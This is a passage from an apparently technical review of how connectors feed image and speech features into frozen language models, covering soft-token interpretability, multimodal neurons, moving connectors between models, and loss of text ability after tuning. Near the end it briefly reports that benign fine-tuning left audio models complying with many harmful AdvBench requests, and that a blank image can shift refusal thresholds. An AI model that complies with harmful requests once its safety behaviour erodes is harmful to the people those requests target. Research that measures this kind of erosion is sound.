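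Some of the most informative results come from changing the training of one system, OLMo with CLIP, in which 72.3% of soft tokens were interpretable:

| Change | Effect on interpretable share (points) | Nearest words shared with the original, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Different random seed | +0.4 | 2.5 |
| Linear connector | −0.2 | 2.1 |
| Captions of one sentence | −2.5 | 1.8 |
| Language model trained too | +5.5 | 1.9 |
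| Answering only "top" or "bottom", language model frozen | −34.2 | 0.0 |

The linear connector did as well as the MLP, which fits the GPT-J results. A new seed changed about half of the nearest words but hardly affected the total, so there seem to be many similar solutions rather than one correct mapping to words.

The last row comes from a system trained only to tell whether an object was in the upper or lower part of the picture. Its soft tokens shared no nearest words with the original, and those that still passed matched generic words such as "upper" and "background". So the language model doesn't force its inputs to look like descriptions. Captioning makes the soft tokens word-like because the model must produce many different words about the image. If this system answered its questions well, its soft tokens were close to pure steering.

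Krojer and colleagues also found that soft tokens at the language model's input were usually closest to text vectors from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, a pattern they call the mid-layer leap. A word's embedding is the same in every sentence, and the model needs several layers to combine it with its context. An image encoder has already combined each patch with its surroundings, so its output may have more in common with mid-layer text vectors than with word embeddings.

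This helps explain why comparisons with word embeddings gave mixed results. Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, found that the nearest word embeddings were unrelated to the image patches, with cosine similarities around 0.1. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) instead reports a partial match with the input embeddings. The choice of language model may explain some of the difference. Kim, Ranjan and colleagues used a Qwen2.5 model. In the LatentLens tests, EmbeddingLens gave fitting words for fewer than 20% of soft tokens with Qwen2, but for 34 to 62% with OLMo. Soft tokens for speech can also lie far from every word embedding.

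### How soft tokens can have related neighbors in a separate cone

It may seem contradictory that soft tokens lie in their own cone but have neighbors with related meanings. The two measurements depend on different parts of the vectors, as a little algebra shows. Write a soft token's vector as v = m + a, where m is the average over many images and a is what distinguishes this patch. Write a text vector as w = n + b in the same way. Their dot product is

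v · w = m·n + a·n + m·b + a·b

LatentLens holds v fixed and ranks many candidate vectors w. If the candidates have about the same length, m·n and a·n don't affect the order, because they are the same for every candidate. The order then depends on m·b + a·b, and a·b is large when the patch and the text differ from their averages in the same way. A patch of grass can therefore be closer to "lawn" than to "car" even if it is far from both. The best matches at layer 16 typically had cosines of about 0.15 to 0.4, which correspond to angles of more than 60 degrees.

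Shukor and Cord average over all tokens before comparing. This cancels much of a and b and leaves mostly m and n, the two general directions. The ranking of neighbors can therefore still be meaningful when the score by their measure is low. They also found that the cone effect was weaker when they compared individual tokens and took the median.

The term m·b can distort the nearest-neighbor results, because it favors the same text vectors whatever the image shows. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues report this problem in three of the released models, where a few text vectors were the nearest neighbors of most soft tokens. They fixed it by centering and rescaling each dimension separately for images and text, which removes m and n. The interpretable share then stayed at roughly 50 to 80% across all layers, whereas two of the three models had previously averaged 33 to 35%.

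### Neurons that turn image content into words

The frozen language model still has to turn connector outputs that resemble mid-layer text into predictions of words. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and Torralba (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, looked for the parts of the model that do this. Their system was much like the BEIT version of the linear experiment, with GPT-J, a linear connector and an encoder trained only on images. They could not decode the connector's outputs into descriptions of the image, and concluded that "translation between modalities occurs deeper within the transformer". Their failure to decode the outputs may reflect the decoding method as much as the outputs themselves, since LatentLens revealed much that older methods missed.

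Schwettmann and colleagues studied neurons in GPT-J's feedforward networks. Such a network computes an activation for each neuron, multiplies it by that neuron's fixed vector, and adds the results to the residual stream. Applying the model's output matrix to a neuron's vector shows which words the neuron makes more likely. For example, neuron 9058 in layer 12 is most active on image regions that contain water, and it promotes words such as "swim", "fishes" and "water". GPT-J's weights were frozen, so the neuron's link to these words must have come from training on text alone.

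Finding such a neuron doesn't prove that the model depends on it. In *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023) used another method to pick out neurons in LLaVA and InstructBLIP, then disturbed them. The output changed a lot, sometimes into gibberish. This is causal evidence that the neurons matter, but the gibberish could mean that they are needed for producing language in general.

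In *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, Sato and Takagi (2025) ran a more careful comparison on MiniGPT-4. For each of 90 images, they selected neurons linked to one object and added random noise to them at the image positions. They then checked whether the caption still mentioned that object, and whether captions for other images still mentioned other objects. Adding noise to neurons selected by Schwettmann and colleagues' method suppressed the target object well but also damaged other content, in one case turning a caption about a bear into a string of the letter R. With neurons selected by Pan and colleagues' method, mentions of other objects were almost unaffected, but the target often stayed in the caption.

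Sato and Takagi's own method did best at removing the target while leaving the rest. It selects neurons whose activity changes when an image editor removes the object from the picture. The three methods also selected neurons at different depths of the model, with Schwettmann and colleagues' mostly in early layers, Sato and Takagi's in middle and later ones, and Pan and colleagues' concentrated in the last. These results support the idea that the language model turns image content into words, but researchers have not agreed on which neurons do it.

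The language model may also process the image in other ways. Kim, Ranjan and colleagues trained LLaVA models in which soft tokens could not attend to one another. This lowered the average score on two vision-heavy benchmarks from 39.3 to 24.9 with a 3-billion-parameter language model, but only from 45.0 to 40.8 with a 7-billion-parameter one. They trained both language models along with the connectors, so the result may not hold for frozen ones. Krojer and colleagues found that soft tokens change much less in a frozen model. Their cosine similarity to their input often stayed above 0.8 into the middle layers, whereas it fell from 0.96 to 0.10 in Qwen2-VL, which has a trained language model.

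### Does the connector or the language model recognize new details?

Verma, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes*, approached the question by giving a finished system something new to learn. They took LLaVA-1.5 and trained its MLP connector further to classify images from four specialized areas, keeping the language model fixed. Before and after this training, they also trained a separate small classifier, called a probe, on the connector's output. If the connector had learned to extract more of the relevant detail, the probe should have improved. These are the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on a scale of 0 to 100:

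| Images | Probe, before | Probe, after | Whole system, before | Whole system, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf diseases | 57.0 | 41.3 | 10.6 | 22.2 |
| Textures | 64.0 | 47.4 | 18.8 | 45.1 |
| Skin diseases | 31.1 | 21.8 | 6.6 | 29.3 |
| Photographs from disasters | 75.0 | 60.3 | 51.7 | 62.3 |

The system improved in all four areas, but the probe got worse. Verma and colleagues conclude that the language model identifies the specialized attributes, even when its weights are frozen, and that the new training only helps the connector make better use of the language model.

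The results do count against one version of steering, in which the connector itself classifies the image and passes on the answer. If it did, a probe should have found the answer easily. Even before the extra training, the soft tokens contained far more about leaf diseases than the system could use (57.0 against 10.6). The connector could therefore improve the system without extracting more, just by presenting the same information in a form that suited the language model.

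The drop in the probe's scores is harder to interpret. After training, the whole system did better than the probe on skin diseases and on photographs from disasters. All of the system's information about an image passes through the soft tokens, so they probably contained more than the probe could find. The vectors may have become harder for a small classifier to use. Shukor and Cord found that soft tokens grow in magnitude during training, which can make a probe harder to train. LLaVA-1.5's language model had also been trained on images before this experiment, so the frozen model could have learned some of its visual skills then. When Verma and colleagues trained the language model too, the system reached 59.8 on leaf diseases and 49.5 on skin diseases, far above what training the connector alone achieved.

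### Why a frozen model can use soft tokens at all

One explanation is that networks trained on images and networks trained on text develop similar internal structures. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) tested this without connecting any models. It compared which Wikipedia images a vision model represents similarly with which of their captions a language model represents similarly. Language models that were better at predicting text matched vision models more closely.

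This would explain why a matrix can do most of what a connector does, and why DINOv2, trained without text, gave soft tokens about as interpretable as CLIP's. The rotation from the SAVERA comparison is stronger evidence than an ordinary linear connector because it can't rearrange concepts freely, but its caption score was low.

Another explanation is that transformers can process almost any sequence of vectors. Shukor and Cord favor a version based on the architecture. Each block adds only a small update to the residual stream, and normalization layers rescale vectors before each component, so long image vectors and short text vectors enter each component at a similar scale. The similarity between image and text rose to 0.45 in one system and 0.58 in another when measured inside the blocks, right after attention.

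*Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers* (2023) supports the general-purpose view with a different kind of evidence. Inserting a frozen block from a language model into image networks improved their results, even on tasks that involve no language. *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) makes a similar case using tasks far from text, such as protein folding.

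All of these blocks had already been trained on text, so their success could come from that training rather than from the architecture. Shukor and Cord's measurements also come from pretrained models. Frozen and Flamingo both did much worse when their language models started without pretraining. The architecture may explain why a transformer can take in unfamiliar vectors, but it can't supply the knowledge needed to describe them.

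Steering seems to explain the gain from an encoder with random weights, and probably much of what happens in narrow tasks with answers like "top" or "bottom". But it can't be the whole explanation either, since a general push toward caption-like text wouldn't let a system name the right animal out of 50 in 59% of cases. The three explanations are compatible, and all of them probably contribute to captioning. Shared structure seems to be the main reason the connector has so little to learn, because it accounts for both the linear results and the related neighbors.

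Similarity measures can't show how much each contributes, because they don't measure what the language model uses. Shukor and Cord found that systems with higher similarity between image and text vectors did better on benchmarks and described fewer objects that weren't there. But they compared stages of the same training run and a few variants of one system, and training could have improved both independently. The link did not hold in the LatentLens experiments, where systems with DINOv2 wrote much worse captions than those with CLIP (about 4.4 against 6.8 on a ten-point scale), even though their soft tokens were about as interpretable.

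Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the content LatentLens finds affects the model's output. One test would be to shift the soft tokens for a dog along the direction that separates "dog" from "cat" in mid-layer text, and see whether the caption changes from "dog" to "cat". A random shift of the same size would be the control.

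## Experiments that move a trained connector to another language model

Experiments so far suggest that a connector's soft tokens don't work in a second language model after a simple conversion, as they should if the connector had learned a general translation of images or sound into language. A conversion fitted on words can move words from one model to another quite well, but a connector's soft tokens are useless after it. Developers can still save effort by training an old connector further with the new model, or by using a connector that builds its output from word embeddings.

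### Moving words between models

Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026), in *Are All Models Multimodal?*, tested the idea in three steps, with every encoder and language model frozen. They began with plain words. Each language model has its own embedding matrix, so the same word has a different vector in each. The team took the tokens that two models share, such as the 82,663 common to Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma-3-4B. They put the first model's embeddings into the rows of a matrix X and the second model's into Y, then solved for the matrix

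W = argmin ‖XW − Y‖²

This is least squares, the standard way to fit a line to points, and it needs no training steps. They fitted W on 80% of the shared tokens, then replaced Gemma's embeddings for all the shared tokens with converted embeddings from the donor model.

The team also tried a rotation in place of W, and they rescaled all converted vectors to Gemma's usual vector length. In the table, "right word nearest" is the share of held-out tokens whose converted vector was closer to Gemma's embedding of the same token than to any other embedding. To check whether Gemma could still handle text, they used PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most likely of four continuations.

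| Donor and conversion | Right word nearest (%) | Average cosine with the right word | PIQA (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Gemma | – | – | 78.73 | 57.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, least squares | 97.80 | 0.61 | 77.48 | 56.40 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, least squares | 99.08 | 0.63 | 76.82 | 56.70 |
| Phi-2, least squares | 97.35 | 0.45 | 74.16 | 49.30 |
| Qwen3-4B, rotation | 97.59 | 0.53 | 53.86 | 27.95 |
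| SmolLM2-1.7B, rotation | 98.64 | 0.54 | 51.63 | 26.10 |
| Phi-2, rotation | 97.87 | 0.34 | 56.37 | 27.90 |
| Qwen3-4B, random rotation | 0.02 | 0.00 | 49.78 | 25.80 |

With least squares, Gemma lost as little as 1.25 points on PIQA. Between 79 and 86% of the tokens in the test questions had converted embeddings, and a random rotation reduced Gemma's scores to chance, so the good scores depended on the conversion. But 62 to 72% of the tokens were among those the team had used to fit W. Gemma also only had to rank the given answers, not write its own.

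The best rotation put the right word nearest about as often as least squares did, yet left Gemma's answers close to guessing. The nearest-word test allows large errors, while the frozen model computes with the converted vector itself, including its error. To pass the test, the converted vector for "dog" only has to be closer to Gemma's "dog" than to any other word. In a sample of 5,000 Gemma embeddings, the nearest other word was typically 74 degrees away. A converted vector can therefore be 58 degrees off, a cosine of 0.53, and still have the right word as its nearest neighbor.

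The size of the error doesn't predict the scores either. Least squares from Phi-2 had a lower average cosine than the rotation from Qwen3-4B (0.45 against 0.53) but scored 20 points higher on PIQA. Some errors must do more harm than others, and one candidate is an error that all words share. A model's average embedding isn't zero, and a rotation generally can't move the donor's average onto Gemma's. When the team subtracted the rotated vectors' average from each one and added Gemma's average, PIQA rose to 75.30% with Phi-2 as the donor, but only to 64.47% with Qwen3-4B and 56.26% with SmolLM2. A retrieval test can miss a shared error because it may hardly change which word is nearest.

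### Why vector length matters

The average length of a word embedding is 50.8 in Gemma-3-4B and 1.03 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. When Kielian and colleagues scaled the converted vectors to length 1, PIQA scores fell to between 49% and 53% with every donor, although the directions were unchanged. Multiplying the least-squares vectors by the average length of Gemma's own embeddings restored the scores. The lengths didn't have to match exactly, because without rescaling, the least-squares vectors were 56 to 68% as long as Gemma's, and the PIQA score with Qwen3-4B as the donor was still 77.48%.

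Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, give a formula that may explain the collapse. It relies on the normalization before each component, which makes the size of an update independent of the vector's length. If the vector h receives an update of length C at an angle φ to it, h turns by an angle θ, where

tan θ = C sin φ / (‖h‖ + C cos φ)

If C is 10 and φ is 90 degrees, a vector of length 50 turns by 11 degrees. A vector of length 1 turns by 84 degrees, so the first update would nearly erase the word's direction.

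Li and colleagues studied the opposite problem, soft tokens whose vectors are too long. In LLaVA-1.5, the average length is 40.0 for soft tokens and 1.08 for words. The averages are 56.9 and 0.86 in Qwen2.5-VL, and 4.6 and 0.80 in GLM-4.1V, whose connector shrinks the vectors more. Long vectors change direction slowly from layer to layer, which fits Krojer and colleagues' finding that soft tokens change little in a frozen model. Li and colleagues argue that this makes it harder for text to find the relevant part of an image. They add layer normalization after the connector, which centers and rescales each vector, and initialize it to give vectors the average length of a word embedding. With the LLaVA-1.5 design, this improved results on both image benchmarks and text-only tests. The text-only gain means that they also trained the language model, since a frozen one would answer text questions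 exactly as before.

### One linear layer from speech to Gemma

In the second step, Kielian and colleagues trained a connector from the encoder of Whisper-Small, an OpenAI speech recognizer, into Gemma-3-4B. The encoder returns 50 vectors of 768 numbers per second of speech, and each becomes one soft token of 2,560 numbers. The connector has one matrix, with layer normalization before and after it. Layer normalization has two learned numbers per dimension, so the parameter count is

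- matrix: 768 × 2,560 = 1,966,080
- bias: 2,560
- normalization before the matrix: 2 × 768 = 1,536
- normalization after the matrix: 2 × 2,560 = 5,120

The total is 1,975,296 parameters, roughly 0.05% of Gemma's 4 billion. The connector is the speech counterpart of Merullo and colleagues' single matrix that maps images into GPT-J.

The team trained the connector on LibriSpeech, 960 hours of English audiobooks. They measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. It was 2.98% on clean recordings and 7.31% on harder ones. Whisper-Small's own decoder, which normally writes its transcripts, had error rates of 4.05% and 8.36%.

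Kielian and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't make their system the better recognizer. Their connector was trained on LibriSpeech, which Whisper-Small was not, and it feeds a much larger language model. Their scoring also counts numerals and abbreviations in Whisper's transcripts as errors. Under Whisper's own scoring rules, the gap narrows, with error rates of 2.88% for their system and 3.44% for Whisper-Small on clean speech, and 7.16% and 7.55% on harder speech. With Moonshine-Base, which was trained on LibriSpeech, the original decoder did better than the best connector (3.62% against 3.79% on clean speech).

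Gemma-3-4B was also trained on images, which might have prepared it for soft tokens. This image training can't have been essential, because the same kind of connector reached 3.24% on clean speech with the text-only Gemma-2-2B.

The speech results complicate the advice to match the length of word embeddings. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose word embeddings have a length of about 1, fixing the soft tokens at that length gave an error rate of 5.61% on clean speech, compared with 4.30% when the connector could learn one common length. The experiment changed the normalization before and after the matrix together, so the output length may not account for the whole difference. The connectors for this model ended up producing soft tokens almost 13 times as long as its word embeddings, while those for the Gemma models stayed within 12% of the usual length. A frozen model seems to work with long soft tokens,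 and may even work better with them if the slow change in their direction preserves the speech content across layers.

### Passing speech on to a second language model

In the third step, the team took connectors trained with one language model and tried to pass their output to another. They converted the output with a bridge, a linear map from the first model's input space to the second's. The table shows results for the move from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-3-4B, with word error rates on clean speech. The PIQA column shows how well the same bridge converts words.

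| Bridge fitted on | PIQA (%) | Errors, Whisper connector (%) | Errors, Moonshine connector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words, least squares | 77.15 | 263.67 | 331.45 |
| Speech transcripts | 54.24 | 374.90 | 394.50 |
| Wikipedia text | 59.47 | 475.17 | 490.78 |
| Whisper connector's output | 52.50 | 3.22 | 75.35 |
| Moonshine connector's output | 51.90 | 67.35 | 4.29 |
| Both connectors' output | 51.96 | 3.09 | 4.27 |
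| Half Wikipedia, half Whisper connector's output | 57.56 | 3.26 | 154.00 |

Bridges fitted only on words or text failed in all 113 pairings of a bridge with a speech connector. All 628,167 transcripts had error rates of at least 50%. Error rates can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. The bridges fitted on text did almost perfectly on the task they were trained for, which was to let the second model copy a text from the first model's embeddings. Adding random noise to those embeddings during training, to prepare the bridges for less familiar vectors, didn't help.

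A bridge fitted on a connector's own output worked. The Whisper connector had an error rate of 3.24% in Gemma-2-2B and 3.22% in Gemma-3-4B with the bridge. This is weaker evidence of a shared language than it looks, because fitting the bridge required both transcribed recordings and gradients through Gemma-3-4B, as training a new connector does. The bridge's matrix also has three times as many weights as a new connector. Kielian and colleagues note that such a bridge could succeed even if the two models' input spaces were unrelated, since it receives information from the same recordings.

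Trying the bridge on a connector that was not used to fit it is a fairer test of whether the translation is general. The bridge failed in 14 of 16 transfers to the other encoder's connector, with an error rate above 98% on a typical utterance. In the other two, the error rate on a typical utterance was 21 or 24%, but runaway text and, in one case, empty outputs made the overall rates much higher.

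The team trained a second connector for each encoder with the same data and starting weights but a different optimizer. In Gemma-2-2B, the second connectors worked about as well as the originals, but after the bridge they made more errors. The error rate was 6.54% for the second Moonshine connector, compared with 4.29% for the original, and 40.49% for the second Whisper connector, compared with 3.22%. The details of a connector's output therefore depend on its training run as well as on the two models it joins.

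A single bridge fitted on both connectors worked about as well for each as a separate bridge did, so a linear map has enough capacity for both. The map could still contain two largely separate solutions instead of a common translation, because the Whisper connector's soft tokens occupy at most 769 of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions and the Moonshine connector's at most 417. Fitting on both connectors also didn't reliably help with the twins, and the Moonshine twin's error rate rose to 12.78%.

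### Why words are a poor guide to soft tokens

Speech soft tokens lie far from any word embedding. Their median cosine similarity to the nearest one was 0.11 to 0.14, depending on the language model and encoder, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 between real words and their nearest other word. Speech soft tokens also vary along different directions from word embeddings. Kielian and colleagues ranked the directions of Gemma-2-2B's input space by how much of the word embeddings' squared length lies along them. The first 64 directions accounted for 28% of the total for held-out words but only 5 to 7% for speech soft tokens. Fitting a conversion on words therefore gives little information about many of the directions that matter for speech.

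Moving soft tokens closer to words doesn't fix this. Least squares followed by layer normalization gave vectors about as close to the nearest word as real words are (0.42 to 0.63), but the second model still couldn't transcribe them. Their median cosine with the vectors from a connector trained directly into Gemma-3-4B, for the same moments of speech, was 0.08, compared with 0.55 for the working bridge.

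These results are evidence against the idea that the connector translates sound into word embeddings. It could still translate sound into the vectors that a model computes for words in context, which image soft tokens resembled in the LatentLens experiments. Kielian and colleagues fitted their bridges only at the input, so a natural next test is to fit one on pairs of mid-layer text vectors. Their experiments also covered only the recognition of read English speech, with one training run per setup and language models of at most 4 billion parameters.

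### VPGTrans: an old connector as a starting point

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2023), in *VPGTrans*, had already tried a word-based conversion for images. They moved BLIP-2's Q-Former between frozen language models. The Q-Former itself can stay the same, but the linear layer after it must match the new model's width. If the old layer computes W_s x + b_s, and W_c and b_c convert the old model's word embeddings into the new model's, the new layer starts as

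W_c(W_s x + b_s) + b_c

Without further training, the transferred connector performed no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues contrast this result with earlier work in which soft tokens learned for a text task transferred between models.

The conversion was still a useful starting point. When only the linear layer was trained, one pass through the data gave a caption score of 130.2 starting from the conversion and 126.1 starting from random weights. After three passes, the difference shrank to 0.6 points. In the full method, Zhang and colleagues train the linear layer alone for one pass at five times the normal learning rate, then train it together with the Q-Former.

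| Language model and training | VQAv2 (%) | GQA (%) | OKVQA (%) | GPU hours | Training pairs (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, original BLIP-2 | 54.3 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 631.5 | 129 |
| OPT-6.7B, moved from OPT-2.7B | 57.2 | 36.2 | 39.8 | 59.0 | 13.8 |
| FlanT5-XXL, original BLIP-2 | 65.2 | 44.7 | 45.9 | 684.0 | 121.6 |
| FlanT5-XXL, moved from FlanT5-XL | 65.2 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 32.4 | 5.3 |

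Moving a connector greatly reduces training time, although the hours for the moved versions leave out the time spent training the first connector. Part of what transfers is what the Q-Former learned about images in stage one, without a language model. But stage one can't explain all of the reduction, because the comparison systems in the smaller experiments also started from it. In those experiments, a Q-Former moved from OPT-125M to OPT-2.7B still reached the same caption score ten times faster.

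Moving a connector between model families was harder, especially for small models. When Zhang and colleagues trained only the linear layer, a Q-Former moved from OPT-350M to FlanT5-base scored 1.1 on captions, compared with 122.1 after full training. A Q-Former moved from OPT-2.7B to FlanT5-XL scored 106.5 with only the linear layer trained and 133.2 after full training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models arrange words in more similar ways. If so, Kielian and colleagues' failures might be less severe with language models above 4 billion parameters.

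A visual module can work in a second model without further training if the two models share enough layers. *Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates* (2025) describes training an image encoder with a 37-billion-parameter version of Llama-70B that keeps the early layers and the last one but skips most of the later half. The encoder then worked with the full Llama-70B. It needed no conversion because the layers that first process the soft tokens were the same in both models.

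### Connectors built from word embeddings

Another approach is to make the connector's output portable by design. Liao, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *LangBridge*, train a connector to give each image patch a set of weights over 19,200 tokens that the Llama and Qwen vocabularies share. The soft token is the weighted average of those tokens' embeddings:

v = Σᵢ pᵢeᵢ

A developer can change the language model by keeping the weights pᵢ and replacing the embeddings eᵢ with the new model's. The connector in *AlignVLM* (2025) also outputs a weighted average of word embeddings. This average can't have a larger norm than the largest embedding in it, so the design prevents the soft tokens with very large norms that Li and colleagues criticize.

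Liao and colleagues trained a connector on captions with Qwen2-0.5B and then used it with Llama-3-8B. The moved connector scored 64.1 on GQA, compared with 63.2 for an MLP trained on the same captions with Llama-3-8B. With Qwen2.5-14B, the moved connector matched the MLP on GQA but scored lower on MME (1,963 against 2,038). In both cases, though, instruction tuning on 665,000 examples followed the move and could have corrected a poor match between the connector and the new language model. The experiment lacks a control in which a connector skips the caption stage and goes straight to instruction tuning.

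Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LegoSLM*, test a swap without retraining, but they replace the speech encoder and keep the language model. Their encoder outputs a probability for every token in Gemma's vocabulary at each moment, and Gemma receives its own token embeddings averaged with these probabilities as weights. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B with one encoder, then substituted three others trained on different recordings. The error rate rose from 6.1% to between 6.7% and 8.1%. With an ordinary linear connector, the same substitutions gave error rates of at least 165%.

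The shared vocabulary gives the outputs of all encoders a common meaning, which free soft tokens lack. However, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma because the frozen model tended to hallucinate in their early trials with a linear connector. Kielian and colleagues didn't test connectors built from word embeddings, so it is uncertain whether such a connector could move between two frozen language models without further training.

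## Tests of what the language model keeps

A frozen language model answers text-only prompts exactly as it did without the connector, because its weights haven't changed, so this hardly needs testing. When a prompt contains an image or a recording, however, the same model can fail to follow an instruction, replace a word in the picture with a likely one, or refuse different requests than it would in text. Training the language model usually reduces its text ability somewhat, but recent methods recover most of the loss, which weakens the case for freezing but doesn't eliminate it.

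### Why the guarantee covers only text

A text-only prompt uses none of the connector's weights, but the outputs stay the same only if the developer also switches off any adapter or LoRA update and leaves the prompt format and the embedding and output matrices unchanged. An adapter or LoRA update lowered the text score in the smaller Omni-Embed-Mini system. Test runs can still differ slightly. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, report that repeated runs of the same model weren't identical even without random sampling.

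Soft tokens change the computation through attention. Take a text position that comes after an image, in the first block of the model. Its attention weights now cover the soft tokens as well as the earlier text, and they still sum to one. Let m be the total weight on the soft tokens, a the output that attention would have produced from the text alone, and b the weighted average of the soft tokens' values. The new output is

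(1 − m)a + mb = a + m(b − a)

This is exact when the model encodes only the distances between tokens and the image doesn't change the distances between words. Softmax gives every position a positive weight, so m, the total weight on the soft tokens, is never exactly zero, even for a blank image. If m is 0.2, a fifth of the attention output comes from the soft tokens. The residual stream at that position then differs from the text-only case, so the next block computes different queries, keys and values, and the difference carries into later blocks.

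Freezing the weights does not usefully limit how far the model's behavior can drift. The size of b − a depends on the soft tokens, and training the connector favors soft tokens that lower the loss on captions or answers, whether or not they preserve the model's other behavior.

An image's place in the prompt also determines which vectors it changes. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so text before the image keeps, at every layer, the same vectors it would have without the image. The vectors change only from the image onward, including at the position from which the model starts its answer.

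### What ordinary tuning costs, and three remedies

*Wings* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) trained language models on roughly the same image data as LLaVA-1.5 and then gave them 16 text-only tests. Qwen1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, got worse on 12 of them. It lost 9.70 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 13.33 on RACE-High, a reading test. The size of the drop depended heavily on the language model. With the same CLIP encoder, the average over the 16 tests fell by 3.6 points for Qwen1.5 and by only 0.7 for Vicuna.

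Wings attributes the forgetting to a shift in attention. It measures, in more than 100 trained models, how much attention each layer gives to the text before an image and to the text after it. The two amounts rose and fell together across the layers in models that stayed good at text, but diverged in models that had forgotten more. However, the text-only tests contain no image to draw attention away, so the shift can't directly cause the losses on those tests. Changes to the weights more likely cause both the shift and the losses.

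Their remedy adds two small attention modules beside the main attention in every layer, one for image features and one for text, and a router that sets how much each contributes. The method still trains the language model, at a low learning rate.

In *NeuPAT*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead choose which neurons in the language model may change. They run small samples of text and images through the model and score each neuron by its typical activation times the size of its output vector. In each layer, they label as important for text the smallest group of neurons that accounts for 80% of the total text score, and they do the same for images. Neurons important only for text, about 20%, stay frozen. Those important only for images, or for neither, are trained without restriction. The largest group, about 45%, is important for both, and a penalty keeps the weights of these neurons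 close to their original values.

*LINGUDISTILL* (Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues, 2026) uses the original language model as the teacher in distillation, where a student model learns to match the teacher's output probabilities as well as the correct answers. Because the teacher has never processed an image, the method combines the teacher's queries at every layer with the student's keys and values, which carry information from the image. It uses the teacher only on datasets that depend mainly on language and knowledge. On documents and other images of text, the student learns from the correct answers alone. The finished system doesn't include the teacher, so distillation doesn't slow it down.

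The table gives average scores from each study. The models and tests differ, so the rows can't be compared with one another.

| Remedy | Text, before tuning | Text, ordinary tuning | Text, with remedy | Images, ordinary tuning | Images, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wings | 61.8 | 58.4 | 62.3 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| NeuPAT | 48.99 | 43.92 | 49.06 | 60.98 | 61.05 |
| LinguDistill | 44.4 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 59.2 | 55.7 |

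The image scores for LinguDistill come mostly from tests of document and text reading, where its system did worse than ordinary tuning. Its "before" column is also a weaker reference than the others, because LinguDistill started from a small vision-language model with 460 million parameters and measured the effect of further tuning. The table therefore doesn't show any ability that the language model lost when it first became a vision-language model.

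Jin and colleagues' main results are for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but they repeated the experiment with five others, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary tuning lowered the models' average scores on five text tests by 3.6 to 9.4 points. With NeuPAT, three of the five models scored above their original average, and the other two scored 0.6 and 1.1 points below it.

### Whether the remedies remove the case for freezing

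Jin and colleagues also tried freezing all neurons and compared the result with NeuPAT on three text tests and three image tests. The average scores were close, with freezing about one point higher on text (55.60 versus 54.41) and about three points lower on images (69.55 versus 72.73).

(This "frozen" version also scored 67.10 on a programming test where the untouched model scored 65.80. A strictly frozen model should score the same. Either the test conditions varied, or some weights outside the neurons changed.)

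But scores on individual tests changed substantially in both directions. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the original Qwen3 model scored 64.6, the ordinarily tuned one 50.4 and the NeuPAT version 56.4. So NeuPAT recovered less than half of the loss in mathematics. Its average matches the original's mainly because it gained 6 points on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. That may be a good trade, but the resulting model has different strengths from the original.

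The remedies may also work less well outside the setting where their developers tuned them. When Jin and colleagues applied Wings to Qwen3, Wings recovered 2.3 of the 5.1 points lost on text, although it had the best image scores of the methods they compared.

The better argument for freezing is that it protects abilities nobody tests. For instance, fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, which none of the three teams measured. A frozen language model can't lose its text refusals in this way. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), three fine-tuned audio models complied with 24 to 66% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, each in the condition where it was most vulnerable. A safety instruction at the start of the prompt reduced this to below 1%, so the models could evidently still refuse but no longer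 did so reliably by default.

Selective training now looks better than freezing if a developer mainly wants good average scores on text and images. Freezing's guarantee that text-only behavior stays exactly the same matters more if the text model has already passed safety tests or serves other users. With a frozen model, the developer can use one set of weights for both text-only and image prompts, whereas a tuned model needs either new tests or the original model kept in memory alongside it.

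### Instructions, knowledge and language habits when an image is present

Experiments by Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that training the connector alone can make a system ignore its instructions. In *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, they trained LLaVA further on one simple image classification set and tested it on others. They trained only the linear connector in one version and also changed the language model with LoRA in the other.

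With LoRA, accuracy on the other sets fell sharply after a single pass through the training data. One model trained this way on handwritten digits described a photograph as "The airplane is 8." Training only the connector for one pass on a set of photographs improved accuracy on other photographs. After two or three passes, however, the system began to produce text that suited its training set, regardless of the question.

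The language model didn't change during the connector-only training, so the new soft tokens alone must have overridden the instruction. The decline of BLIP-2 with OPT during caption training looks like the same problem. (Zhai and colleagues call their result catastrophic forgetting, but they measured image classification, not text ability. Their main finding was that most of the vision-language systems they tested classified images less accurately than their own encoders could.)

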